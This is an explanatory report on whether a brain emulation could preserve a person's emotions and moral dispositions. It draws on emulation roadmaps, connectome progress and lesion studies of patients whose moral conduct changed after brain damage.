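# Can a Brain Emulation Reproduce a Person's Emotions and Moral Character?

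## What is a brain emulation, and what would it have to preserve?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's working parts and their interactions closely enough to behave as the brain did. Emulating the whole brain is usually called whole brain emulation or, more loosely, "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but neuroscientists discuss emulation as a possible tool for studying disease and cognition, and philosophers discuss it because it bears on what a person consists of.

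One part of that second question concerns emotions and morals. If a computer ran a copy of someone's brain, would the copy pity the same people, feel tempted by the same things and keep the same promises as the original? Answering this requires knowing what such a copy would be and how anyone would make it. It also requires an account of emotional and moral character definite enough to show when a copy lacks it.

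### Emulation and simulation

The standard definitions come from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that people in the field call "the roadmap". A simulation mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics the internal causes that produce those results, at some chosen level of description. A footnote makes this stricter. Let a brain have a state x(t) that changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, and an output O(t) that depends on the state:

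x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as the first system's rule f once the states of the two systems are paired off.

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that a copy of a brain probably cannot meet this definition exactly. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which a tiny initial difference grows until the copy behaves differently from the original. They suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done. That seems the right standard for moral character too. Someone who nearly always hands back extra change will occasionally keep it, so a copy that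 keeps it once can still be a good copy if its behavior matches the original's pattern over many occasions.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction between emulation and simulation, and illustrates it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the writer's style and opinions and does well on topics the diary covers. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a memory, whereas an emulation would retrieve the real one or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. A model built from a person's words or choices without copying the brain is a behaviour-based copy, and it counts as a simulation however convincing it is.

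### From a living brain to a running model

Work towards an emulation begins with recordings of neurons in the living animal. Electrodes catch individual electrical spikes from hundreds or a few thousand cells. Optical methods cover many more cells but more slowly. They mostly use calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent indicator brightens as neurons become active. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how others respond, which gives evidence about causes, whereas passive recording gives only correlations. Zanichelli and colleagues want to use these data to set the model's parameters and later to check its predictions against activity left out of the fitting.

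Technicians map the brain's structure after death, and the process destroys the brain. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. Electron microscopy reveals little about the transmitters, receptors and ion channels at those synapses, although these molecules largely determine how strong a connection is and how easily a cell fires. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve it, and can preserve some of the molecular labels.

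The next step is to work out how the mapped parts behave. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, thought this step was badly neglected. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), he objected that the original white paper dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structural data and did not explicitly address "system identification", the problem of finding out how an unknown component turns its inputs into outputs. The published roadmap does have a section on estimating parameters from scans, so his criticism is a little harsh on the final text, but he was right that there was a gap. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge. They add that different settings of a model's neurons and synapses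 can give similar overall activity, so a good match to recordings does not prove that the model's internal settings are right.

Last, the model has to run while connected to senses and a body. Simulated eyes and ears send it input, a simulated or robotic body carries out its commands, and the results of those movements come back as new input. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that simulating the brain and some parts of the body will be enough.

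The procedure depends on the hope that people can copy a brain without understanding it. For emotions, this means that if guilt arises from the way neurons and chemicals interact, a model with the right interactions will produce guilt, even if its makers have no theory of guilt. Sandberg and Bostrom add that builders would still need to know which details are relevant, and would need some understanding of the higher-level phenomena to test the result. For example, a team that didn't know what guilt does in a person could not tell whether the emulation had reproduced it correctly.

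### How much detail, and what counts as success

Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail at which an emulation might have to represent the brain. Level 1 represents only high-level information processing, as classic AI does, and level 2 treats brain regions as connected modules. Level 3 averages the activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 represents individual spiking neurons, and level 5 adds ion channels, membrane voltages and the state of chemical modulation. Level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules, and level 7 adds proteins and gene expression. The remaining levels go down through protein complexes and single molecules to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll on which level an emulation would need, the workshop's participants mostly settled on levels 4 to 6. One participant, John Fiala, thought a model would need at least level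 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or deeper to capture fully what ion channels and other molecular machinery contribute. Others put the minimum for individual properties at level 5.

The poll records expert hunches from 2007, and nothing since has settled the matter. It rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A computer's logic does not depend on the exact path of each electron, so one can copy the logic and ignore the electrons. A turbulent fluid cannot be simplified this way, because small eddies keep altering large ones. Emulation is practical only if the brain resembles the computer at some workable scale. Experimenters have shifted an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, which gives some reason for worry, but this shows that small disturbances can sometimes grow, not that they usually do.

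The same two writers also ranked what an emulation might achieve.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, 1b | Parts list; complete scan | An inventory of components, and a high-resolution scan of the entire brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A record joining the scan to the inventory, object by object |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of basic activity typical of the species, such as sleeping and waking states |
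| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, but no particular person's |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like one particular brain's than any other's, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a social role; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell copy from original |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original brain's |
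| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The copy is correctly described as a continuation of the original person |

A level 4 emulation would already have moral emotions, since these belong to the normal human range, but they would not be those of any particular person. An individual's character first appears at level 5, where the test is lenient. A copy could pass by resembling Anna more than it resembles anyone else alive, and remember her childhood and her trade, yet lie in situations where Anna would have told the truth. Level 6a sounds stricter, but acquaintances see only part of a person's conduct and miss much of what matters morally. So neither criterion fully captures sameness of moral character. The field's two main surveys have both been about whether an emulation can be built. Sandberg and Bostrom left all of level 6 aside as poorly understood and hard to put into testable form,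 and Zanichelli and colleagues exclude the preservation of personality.

### Where the field stands

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. There are about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. For the adult fruit fly, researchers have completed connectomes of a female brain of about 140,000 neurons and a male central nervous system of about 166,000. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents the male map, which Janelia, Google and partners produced. Several groups have imaged the whole brain of the larval zebrafish, but the tracing was still under way as of the 2025 survey. In the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain.

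The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, roughly 0.00007% of a brain, and was taken from the temporal cortex. It contains about 16,000 cells, of which people had fully proofread 104. A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, and between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses. Images of it at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues put the recent cost of reconstruction at about $100 per neuron in zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's.

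Costs may well fall much further. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the survey's project lead, Maximilian Schons, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading alone. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough, thanks to tissue expansion, protein "barcodes" that give neurons distinct colours, and better tracing software. This is a projection by someone with a stake in the field, and no one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

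Computing power is the lesser difficulty. In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* a run with 86 billion model neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. The model has as many parts as a human brain but is nowhere near an emulation of one. Brain scans supplied the density of neurons and the likelihood of connections between small blocks of tissue, with blocks of cortex averaging close to 870,000 model neurons each. Within those limits, a random-number generator chose the individual synapses and their strengths. The synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues judged the biological evidence insufficient to model learning reliably across the whole brain. A 2024 run at Fudan University also had 86 billion neurons, with wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. According to Asimov Press, it simulated about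 five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed. Neither model could contain a person's character, because neither included whatever distinguishes one person's individual synapses from another's.

Above all, the field lacks data. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell resolution; the nearest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm. Human recordings come from patients. In one experiment, surgeons placed dense probes in eight people and isolated 596 neurons in total, at most about a hundred at a time, usually for ten to twenty minutes. Structural mapping can take as long as necessary because it uses dead tissue, but recording is limited by living tissue that scatters light and by the short time patients are available. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect the gap between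 mapping and recording to widen as brains get larger. They propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals, then applying those rules to brains that nobody can record in full. No one yet knows whether rules learned from a fish will apply to the human circuits behind remorse.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation whose investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 survey, reported an estimate of three to eight years for full zebrafish and fruit fly emulations. (The start-up Eon Systems already claims to have emulated a fly brain, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but it had not released the new part of the work.) The institute's estimate for a human brain was a few decades, and running the emulation would take something like an entire data centre. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a functional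 twin of the human brain, including the peripheral nerves, twenty years away. These dates are informed guesses, and the human estimates are for a working human brain, which falls short of a faithful copy of a particular person.

### Emotions, moral dispositions and a lost wallet

What an emulation would have to preserve to reproduce a person's emotions depends on what emotions are, and psychologists disagree about that. Many, including Nico Frijda and Klaus Scherer, describe an emotion as an episode of linked changes. On this view, the person appraises an event as relevant to something they care about. Their body responds, for example with a faster heartbeat or the release of stress hormones. The person has an urge to act, such as to flee, hide, or make amends. They also have a feeling, which is what the episode is like for them. These changes influence one another as they unfold, so a pounding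 heart can make a threat seem more serious than it first did.

A moral disposition, such as honesty or vindictiveness, is a lasting tendency to feel, judge and act in a certain way when others' interests or moral rules are at stake. Moral dispositions depend partly on emotions, because someone who readily feels guilt has a reason to avoid wrongdoing that a colder person lacks. They also depend on things like habits, remembered promises, and beliefs about who owes what to whom.

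Suppose a woman who is short of this month's rent finds a wallet on an empty street. It contains 200 euros and an old man's identity card. She first thinks that the money would cover what she owes and that nobody has seen her, and her hand starts moving towards her pocket. This is temptation, and like any other emotion it comes with an appraisal and an urge. Then she looks at the photograph and imagines the man searching his coat at a shop counter. This is empathy, and it makes her want to return the wallet. When she pictures herself spending the money, her stomach tightens with anticipated guilt. She also needs self-control to hold off the first urge long enough for empathy and guilt to affect her decision. She manages this and walks to the address on the card.

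Now suppose she had been more tired and had kept 50 euros. She sleeps badly, avoids the street, and two days later pushes an envelope with the money through the man's door. She did lapse, but she returned to her usual conduct because her guilt outlasted the temptation and led her to make amends.

A copy of this woman could return the wallet and still fail to reproduce her character. It might act out of fear of a hidden camera, with no thought for the old man. It would then behave as she does on that street, but not in a place where it was certain there were no cameras. The distinction between simulation and emulation therefore applies to character as much as to neurons. To be sure that the copy would act as she would in new situations, we would want the same internal causes to produce its behavior.

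### What "moral equilibrium" means

"Moral equilibrium" here means the balance among a person's emotions, concerns and self-control that keeps their moral conduct recognisably steady and restores it after a disturbance. The phrase is not an established technical term in writing on brain emulation. The woman's envelope is an example of how this balance is restored. Steady conduct can include inconsistencies, since the same woman may cheat on her expenses every spring without feeling guilty. It can also be immoral, as with a practised swindler, whose faithful copy would keep swindling because it would have the same equilibrium.

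The philosopher John Rawls used a similar-sounding term, reflective equilibrium, for a different idea. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), it is a state that a person reaches by reasoning: they compare their general principles with their considered judgements about cases, and revise whichever seems less secure until the two agree. It concerns the coherence of moral beliefs, which doesn't guarantee good conduct. Someone with fully coherent beliefs could still keep the wallets they find instead of returning them. Many decent people have also never tried to reconcile their principles.

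Psychologists have also studied moral licensing, in which people who have recently done good allow themselves some bad, and moral cleansing, in which people who have done wrong make up for it. In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked participants to write a short story about themselves using either flattering or unflattering words, then invited them to give to charity. Those who used the flattering words gave about a fifth as much as those who used the unflattering words. The researchers inferred that people adjust their behaviour to keep their moral self-worth at a comfortable level.

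The finding has not held up well. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Blanken and colleagues tested groups of 105, 150 and 940 participants and failed to reproduce the effect each time. Blanken and two of the same colleagues did find an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation in a 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies. Kuper and Bott then corrected that average for publication bias in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (2019), and their estimates ranged from small to roughly zero. Licensing may occur in some circumstances, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as the mechanism that keeps a person's conduct steady. If a particular person does weigh their good deeds against their bad ones, the copy would have to reproduce that habit too. The envelope through the door looks like cleansing, but guilt about this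 man and this money is enough to explain it without supposing a running total of virtue.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about uploading often fail to distinguish whether the copy reacts as the original did, whether it feels anything, and whether it is the same person. The first question corresponds roughly to levels 5 and 6a of the roadmap, the second to 6b, and the third to 6c.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum draws part of this division in *Everything and More* (2022). He first asks whether a person's connectome would suffice for a broad range of psychological features, including personality and character, and then, if so, whether it would also suffice for personal identity. A project could fail to preserve personal identity and still succeed for many purposes. Mandelbaum's first question covers both character and conscious experience, but the two can be considered separately,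 at least in argument. One can ask whether a copy would return the wallet without deciding whether it would feel anything in doing so.

This report is mainly about whether the copy reacts as the original did, which is the only one of the three questions that observation could settle directly. The question is hard even if we grant that beliefs survive copying. Mandelbaum finds it plausible that a belief is just whatever arises from perception and combines with motives to produce action, but he thinks this account is much less secure when extended to experiences and motivational states. Temptation and guilt are motivational states. If they depend on features of the brain that a wiring diagram omits, a copy could hold all of the woman's opinions about stealing and still keep the 200 euros.

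## What happens to moral character when part of the brain is missing or miscopied?

After certain brain injuries, a patient can still explain correctly why stealing is wrong, yet behave badly for years. These patients are the best evidence available about partial copies, meaning emulations that omit, simplify or wrongly model some part of the original brain or body. If people who lose a region also lose their sense of guilt, a model without that region will probably lack guilt as well. Doctors have recorded what happened to the patients, but extending this to emulations is an inference that nobody has been able to test.

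### Good answers and a ruined life

The classic case is a patient known as EVR. He was a respected accountant with a family when, at 35, he developed a benign tumour behind his forehead. Surgeons removed it, along with much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. This region, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, links emotion to choice. EVR recovered with an IQ well above average. He then went into business with a partner his family had warned him about, went bankrupt, couldn't keep a job, and divorced twice.

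In *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge in a Patient with Acquired Sociopathy* (1991), Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how people ought to behave. They had him think of ways out of awkward social situations, foresee the consequences, and predict what the people in a cartoon would do next. They also gave him psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's interview, which scores the reasons a person gives for moral verdicts on cases such as whether a man may steal a drug he cannot afford for his dying wife. EVR did as well as healthy people or better. He reasoned about morality like a mature adult, considering social duty and sometimes general principles.

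Damasio's explanation is that EVR had lost the feelings that mark an option as bad before a person has finished thinking about it. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he recalls that EVR once listed many possible actions and then said he still wouldn't know what to do. In a test, the examiner supplies the question and plenty of time, and nothing is at stake, which is rarely true of everyday decisions.

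A copy of the woman who found the wallet could have the same fault. The copy would explain well why the old man should get his money back, and an examiner who only asked questions would conclude that her character had survived. But EVR is one man, and most of what he did was foolish rather than wicked. His case shows that a person can still talk soundly about morality after his practical judgement has collapsed. Other patients are better evidence for a collapse of concern for others.

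### Where the verdicts change

In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues compared six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides, twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and twelve healthy people. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. Of these, 18 had no moral content, 11 were moral but impersonal, and 21 involved harming someone directly. Some of the direct harms were easy to reject, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the trouble of raising it. Others were repellent but would save more lives, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers do not find a group of people in hiding.

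The six patients answered most of the scenarios much as everyone else did, but in the hard cases of direct harm they were much more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Researchers call these answers utilitarian, after the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best overall result.

This result is compatible with EVR's normal interview because Kohlberg's interview is scored on the reasons people give, whereas Koenigs and colleagues counted verdicts. The verdicts changed only where revulsion stops most people from deciding by the number of lives saved. A copy with this fault would therefore sound like the original on nearly every moral subject and differ on a small class of questions that an examiner might never think to ask.

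*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a study of people who have trouble identifying their own feelings, cites a similar shift in patients with frontal head injuries and patients with frontotemporal dementia. It suggests that these patients find the thought of personally harming someone less upsetting, and notes that patients with ventromedial damage sweat less than others when they consider dilemmas involving such harm. According to the review *The neurobiology of moral sense*, ventromedial damage can weaken pity, shame and guilt, and patients show little empathy towards victims.

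Damage elsewhere can shift judgement in the opposite direction. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave similar dilemmas to patients who had lost tissue in the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The hippocampus is essential for forming new memories and imagining scenes. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person, and their skin responses showed stronger emotional arousal. The direction of the change therefore depends on which part is missing, and if a copy had several faults, their effects could partly cancel out on a questionnaire.

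### Damage before the rules are learned

EVR had 35 years to learn how decent people behave. In *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1999), Steven Anderson and colleagues studied two adults whose brains were damaged before they could learn this. One, a 20-year-old woman, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a 23-year-old man, had surgery for a frontal tumour at three months. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal basic intelligence, but they lied and stole, showed little or no remorse, and did not change their behaviour when punished.

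Unlike EVR, they also reasoned badly about moral questions. In Kohlberg's interview they argued mostly about avoiding punishment, as young children do. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the early damage had kept them from learning moral rules. With only two patients this could be a coincidence, but evidence from head injuries later in childhood gives the conclusion some support. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* cites studies in which adolescents with such injuries justified their moral judgments less well than healthy people their age, in some cases without giving more utilitarian answers.

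A faulty copy of an adult would start with the adult's moral knowledge and should resemble EVR. An emulation that had to grow up, or to relearn much of what it knew, would be more like Anderson's two patients. Its faults should be easier to notice, because they would show in how it talked about morality as well as in how it behaved.

### Frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia is a group of diseases in which the frontal and temporal lobes waste away, often from middle age. In the behavioural variant, personality and conduct usually change well before memory fails. Researchers can study many more patients with this disease than with focal injuries. In *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (2015), Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues searched a specialist clinic's records and found criminal behaviour in 64 of 171 patients with the behavioural variant (37%),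 against 42 of 545 with Alzheimer's disease (8%). Both diseases destroy brain tissue and impair thinking, so general mental decline doesn't explain the difference.

Many of the offences were minor, such as shoplifting and traffic violations, and a specialist clinic may attract the more troublesome cases. In *Acquired Sociopathy and Frontotemporal Dementia* (2005), Mario Mendez and colleagues found sociopathic behaviour in 16 of 28 patients. When asked, the patients knew that what they had done was wrong and said they were sorry, but they did not act on their remorse or show much concern about the consequences.

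If a copy of the woman with the wallet had a fault like these patients', it would say, perhaps sincerely, that it felt guilty about keeping the 50 euros, but it would never send the money back. It would have lost its moral equilibrium, because nothing would restore its usual conduct after a lapse.

### Scattered injuries

Evidence on crime after brain injury suggests that no single region holds a person's moral character, so the builders of an emulation probably could not preserve it just by copying one region with special care. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, searched the medical literature and found 17 people whose crimes had a clear connection in time with a brain lesion. Fifteen had no known criminal behaviour before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after doctors treated the lesion. Twelve had committed violent crimes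 such as assault, rape or murder. Nine of the lesions were in the middle or lower parts of the frontal lobes, and others were in the temporal lobes or deeper in the brain. At least seven did not touch the ventromedial or neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex.

Darby and colleagues then looked for what the lesions had in common. They traced each one onto a standard brain atlas. Using scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest, they mapped the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the lesion's location, a relationship called functional connectivity. They then overlaid the 17 maps. All 17 locations were functionally connected to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, and 16 to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. A further 23 cases with less certain timing gave almost the same results.

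The shared network overlapped with regions that are active when people weigh up rewards or work out what others think. Surprisingly, it did not overlap with regions associated with empathy or cognitive control, although writers often explain these patients' behavior by a lack of one or the other. Activity at the lesion sites rose with activity in regions involved in avoiding direct harm and fell as activity rose in regions involved in utilitarian choices. These two sets of regions compete when people face moral dilemmas, and the two relations together predicted lesion-related crime better than either did alone. This is the closest lesion research comes to a physical counterpart of moral equilibrium, but the evidence is indirect. Darby and colleagues did not scan the patients' brain activity or test their moral decisions, so the maps show what the injuries would be expected to disturb.

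Newer studies also find that brain networks matter, but their results differ on which ones. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups 61 lesions that were followed by new aggression into two clusters. Fourteen were connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in motivation and control, and 47 to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Of the 30 patients with recorded crimes, 25 were in the ventromedial cluster. Miller and colleagues attribute aggression in that cluster to failing inhibition, but the patients' case descriptions did not differ reliably between the clusters in remorse, empathy or impulsiveness. The results also don't independently confirm the earlier study of crime, because 29 of the patients were in both studies.

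In 2025, Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues studied the brain's connecting fibres in 17 people who had turned to crime after brain damage. Filley (2026), a co-author of the study, describes it in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime*. The injury most often affected the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres joining the amygdala to the orbitofrontal cortex. The researchers compared these lesions with others that had caused different symptoms, and the difference was very unlikely to be chance (p = 4.78 × 10⁻⁸; abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News, *Brain Injury Could Explain Sudden Criminal Behavior*). These may be some of the same 17 people whom Darby and colleagues studied, so the result should not count as a separate replication. If the finding is right, a copy could have every cell of both regions correct and still go wrong because software had failed to trace the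 long fibres between them.

### A dispute about the maps

In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, attacked the technique that Darby, Miller and their colleagues had used. Let C be a table of the normal connections between every pair of brain regions, and let M be a table recording which regions each patient's lesion covers. The network map then reduces to

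LNM = Σ(M × C)

Each lesion only selects rows of C, which the method then adds up. With enough lesions in different places, the total approaches a measure of how strongly each region is connected to the rest of a healthy brain, and it reflects little about the patients. In one test, the researchers took a published map for disturbed sense of agency and replaced the real lesions with random ones 1,000 times. The median correlation between the random maps and the original was 0.84.

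Defenders of the method say they already guard against this by checking whether a map differs from the maps for lesions with other effects. Darby and colleagues compared theirs with 63 such lesions, and Miller and colleagues used 716. *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that van den Heuvel does not think such tests can solve the underlying problem, while František Váša of King's College London takes a position between the two sides. *The origins of evil* analyzed Darby's 17 lesions differently, using brain activity during tasks, and found at most 29.4% overlap between the lesions' maps, which suggests these patients may have less in common than the single network implied.

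The dispute casts serious doubt on whether one network explains all the cases. But the evidence that damage in several separate places can precede a sharp change in conduct comes from the case histories, which van den Heuvel and colleagues' mathematics does not challenge. If anything, a brain emulation would be harder to build without a single moral network, because its builders would have no short list of parts to check.

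### How strong is the evidence from patients?

The case histories also have problems, because they are few and doctors publish the striking ones. An expert commenting on the 2018 study for the Science Media Centre said that many people with similar lesions and no change in behaviour probably never appear in journals. Other causes can contribute to the behaviour too. Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in 1966, had a tumour near his amygdala, and newspapers treated it as the explanation. According to *Forensic neuropathology* (2026), most experts involved in the case thought that nobody could establish a link.

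Most people with brain injuries do not become criminals. Darby and colleagues cite violence or crime in about 9% of patients with traumatic brain injury and 14% of those with frontal injury. Genes, age at injury, earlier personality and social support all seem to make a difference. So we shouldn't conclude that a copy with a damaged frontal lobe would probably turn violent. But crime is a crude measure of character. A man can stop caring whether his wife is unhappy without committing a crime, and a copy that had changed this much would have failed to preserve the original's moral dispositions.

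Timing is the best reason to doubt that something other than brain damage caused these changes. EVR changed after an operation, and two of Darby's patients stopped offending after doctors treated the lesion. The comparison with Alzheimer's disease includes more patients. Together, these findings are good evidence that damage to frontal and temporal circuits can change moral conduct, but much weaker evidence of how often it will do so, or in whom.

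Researchers also disagree about what the utilitarian answers mean. Some people give them because they have thought the problem through, and a utilitarian philosopher would say that the six patients were right. Others may give them because they mind less about hurting someone. Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Cold or calculating?*, linked counterintuitive utilitarian judgements to reduced activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, close to the ventromedial region, and interpreted this as a weaker aversion to harming. Behaviour in the ultimatum game also counts against the idea that the patients had become coldly calculating. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than healthy people do, though accepting would leave them better off.

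On the other hand, the patients still refused to harm people for selfish reasons in Koenigs and colleagues' easier cases, so they had not lost all concern for others. Judging a copy may not require settling the dispute. If the original would never smother the baby and the copy would, the copy has a different moral disposition, even if a philosopher prefers the copy's answer.

### A copy of the cortex alone

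The missing parts discussed so far have mostly been in the cerebral cortex. To save money, someone might instead copy only the cortex, which holds much of what a person knows but contains less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. An account of the brain by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, implies that this would be disastrous for moral character.

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning system includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the striatum. He thinks it makes up about 96% of the brain's volume and starts life with no useful knowledge. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits for drives such as hunger, fear and the wish for company. Byrnes pictures it as a tangle of perhaps a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function.

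The two systems work together in a loop. The cortex produces a thought, such as an image of the old man searching his coat at the shop counter. Other parts of the learning system predict, from experience, how the steering system will react to it. The steering system combines these predictions with its own information from the senses and the body, and sends signals that make the thought feel good or bad, change the heartbeat, or prompt action. The same signals then correct the predictions. On this view, the woman uses her cortex to work out that the man will be upset, but she minds because of her steering system.

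Byrnes argues that social feeling has to begin in the steering system because a system that learns everything from experience needs some signal of which outcomes are worth having. Genes cannot specify a reaction to "pensioner who has lost his wallet", because that idea is learned. He suggests that innate circuits detect simple signs of other people, such as faces and voices, and that imagining another person's feelings briefly triggers a related reaction in the imaginer's own steering system. Compassion would develop from many such episodes.

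Parts of Byrnes's view have good experimental support in animals. When researchers in Catherine Dulac's laboratory activated one type of neuron in the hypothalamus of male mice that would normally attack pups, the mice groomed the pups instead. Dayu Lin and colleagues stimulated another hypothalamic region and made mice attack unsuitable targets, including an inflated glove. The evidence in humans is weaker. In 1969, Alexander Reeves and Fred Plum described a young woman who had fits of rage, overate and developed dementia as a tumour destroyed part of her hypothalamus. This single case is consistent with Byrnes's view but provides little evidence about pity or guilt.

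Byrnes's claim that the learning system starts from nothing is more controversial, since genes shape the layout and early connections of the cortex. His mechanism for compassion is a hypothesis, as he acknowledges. The lesion studies also show that an intact steering system is not enough, since EVR's hypothalamus was undamaged. Byrnes can accommodate this because he places the learned predictions partly in the frontal region that EVR lost, which would also explain why Anderson's two patients never learned what other children learn. But this is an explanation after the fact, and he has not yet used his account to predict anything about these cases.

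Even without his theory, copying the cortex alone would not be enough. Damage to the brainstem can put a person in a coma even when the cortex is intact, so the copy would need some replacement for the signals that keep the cortex awake. Its builders would presumably attach a standard steering system, based on knowledge of many brains. The copy would then have the woman's memories and opinions but an average person's drives. Nobody has measured how much people's innate social circuits differ, so we don't know how much this would change her. If the copy kept learning, signals from the standard steering system would also retrain the habits it inherited from her.

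### When relatives say the person has gone

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives and other close carers of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys the control of movement. The carers rated changes in the patient's memory, language, personality and moral traits, and how far the patient still seemed to be the same person.

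Frontotemporal dementia disrupted patients' perceived identity more than Alzheimer's disease or ALS did. Changes in moral traits were the main predictor of this disruption, and memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers accounted for the other changes. The perceived change of identity also explained why relationships between patients and carers had got worse.

The finding is about what carers perceive, so it does not show that a patient literally became someone else, and the carers may have remembered the patient's former character too kindly. It is still another reason not to judge an individual emulation mainly by its memories and skills. If a copy of a married woman remembered her wedding in detail but had stopped caring about her husband, he would probably feel he was living with a stranger. He might more easily recognise a forgetful copy that was still kind as his wife.

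### What different omissions might do

For each brain part that an emulation might omit or seriously miscopy, the table gives the nearest human condition. The last column is all inference, which is strongest for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and little more than conjecture for the hypothalamus. The cerebellum entry draws on Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman's 1998 description of 20 patients, some of whom became emotionally flat or behaved inappropriately.

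| Part omitted or miscopied | Closest human condition | Likely change in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in a copy of an adult | Damage in adulthood, as in EVR | Sound moral talk, weak guilt, poor decisions; readier to sacrifice one person for several |
| The same region, in an emulation that has to grow up | Damage in infancy | Fails to acquire moral rules; little remorse; childish moral reasoning |
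| Frontal and temporal circuits together | Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia | Knows that an act is wrong and does it; claims remorse but makes no amends |
| Fibres between the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex on the right | Lesions of the right uncinate fasciculus | Possibly a higher risk of violence; most patients with such damage are not violent |
| Hippocampus | Amnesia after damage on both sides | Forgets new promises; refuses more often to harm one person for the sake of others |
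| Anterior cingulate cortex and its connections | Akinetic mutism, in which patients are awake but barely speak or act | Neither keeps the wallet nor returns it, for lack of any urge to act |
| Cerebellum | Cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome | Flattened emotion, or tactless and uninhibited behaviour |
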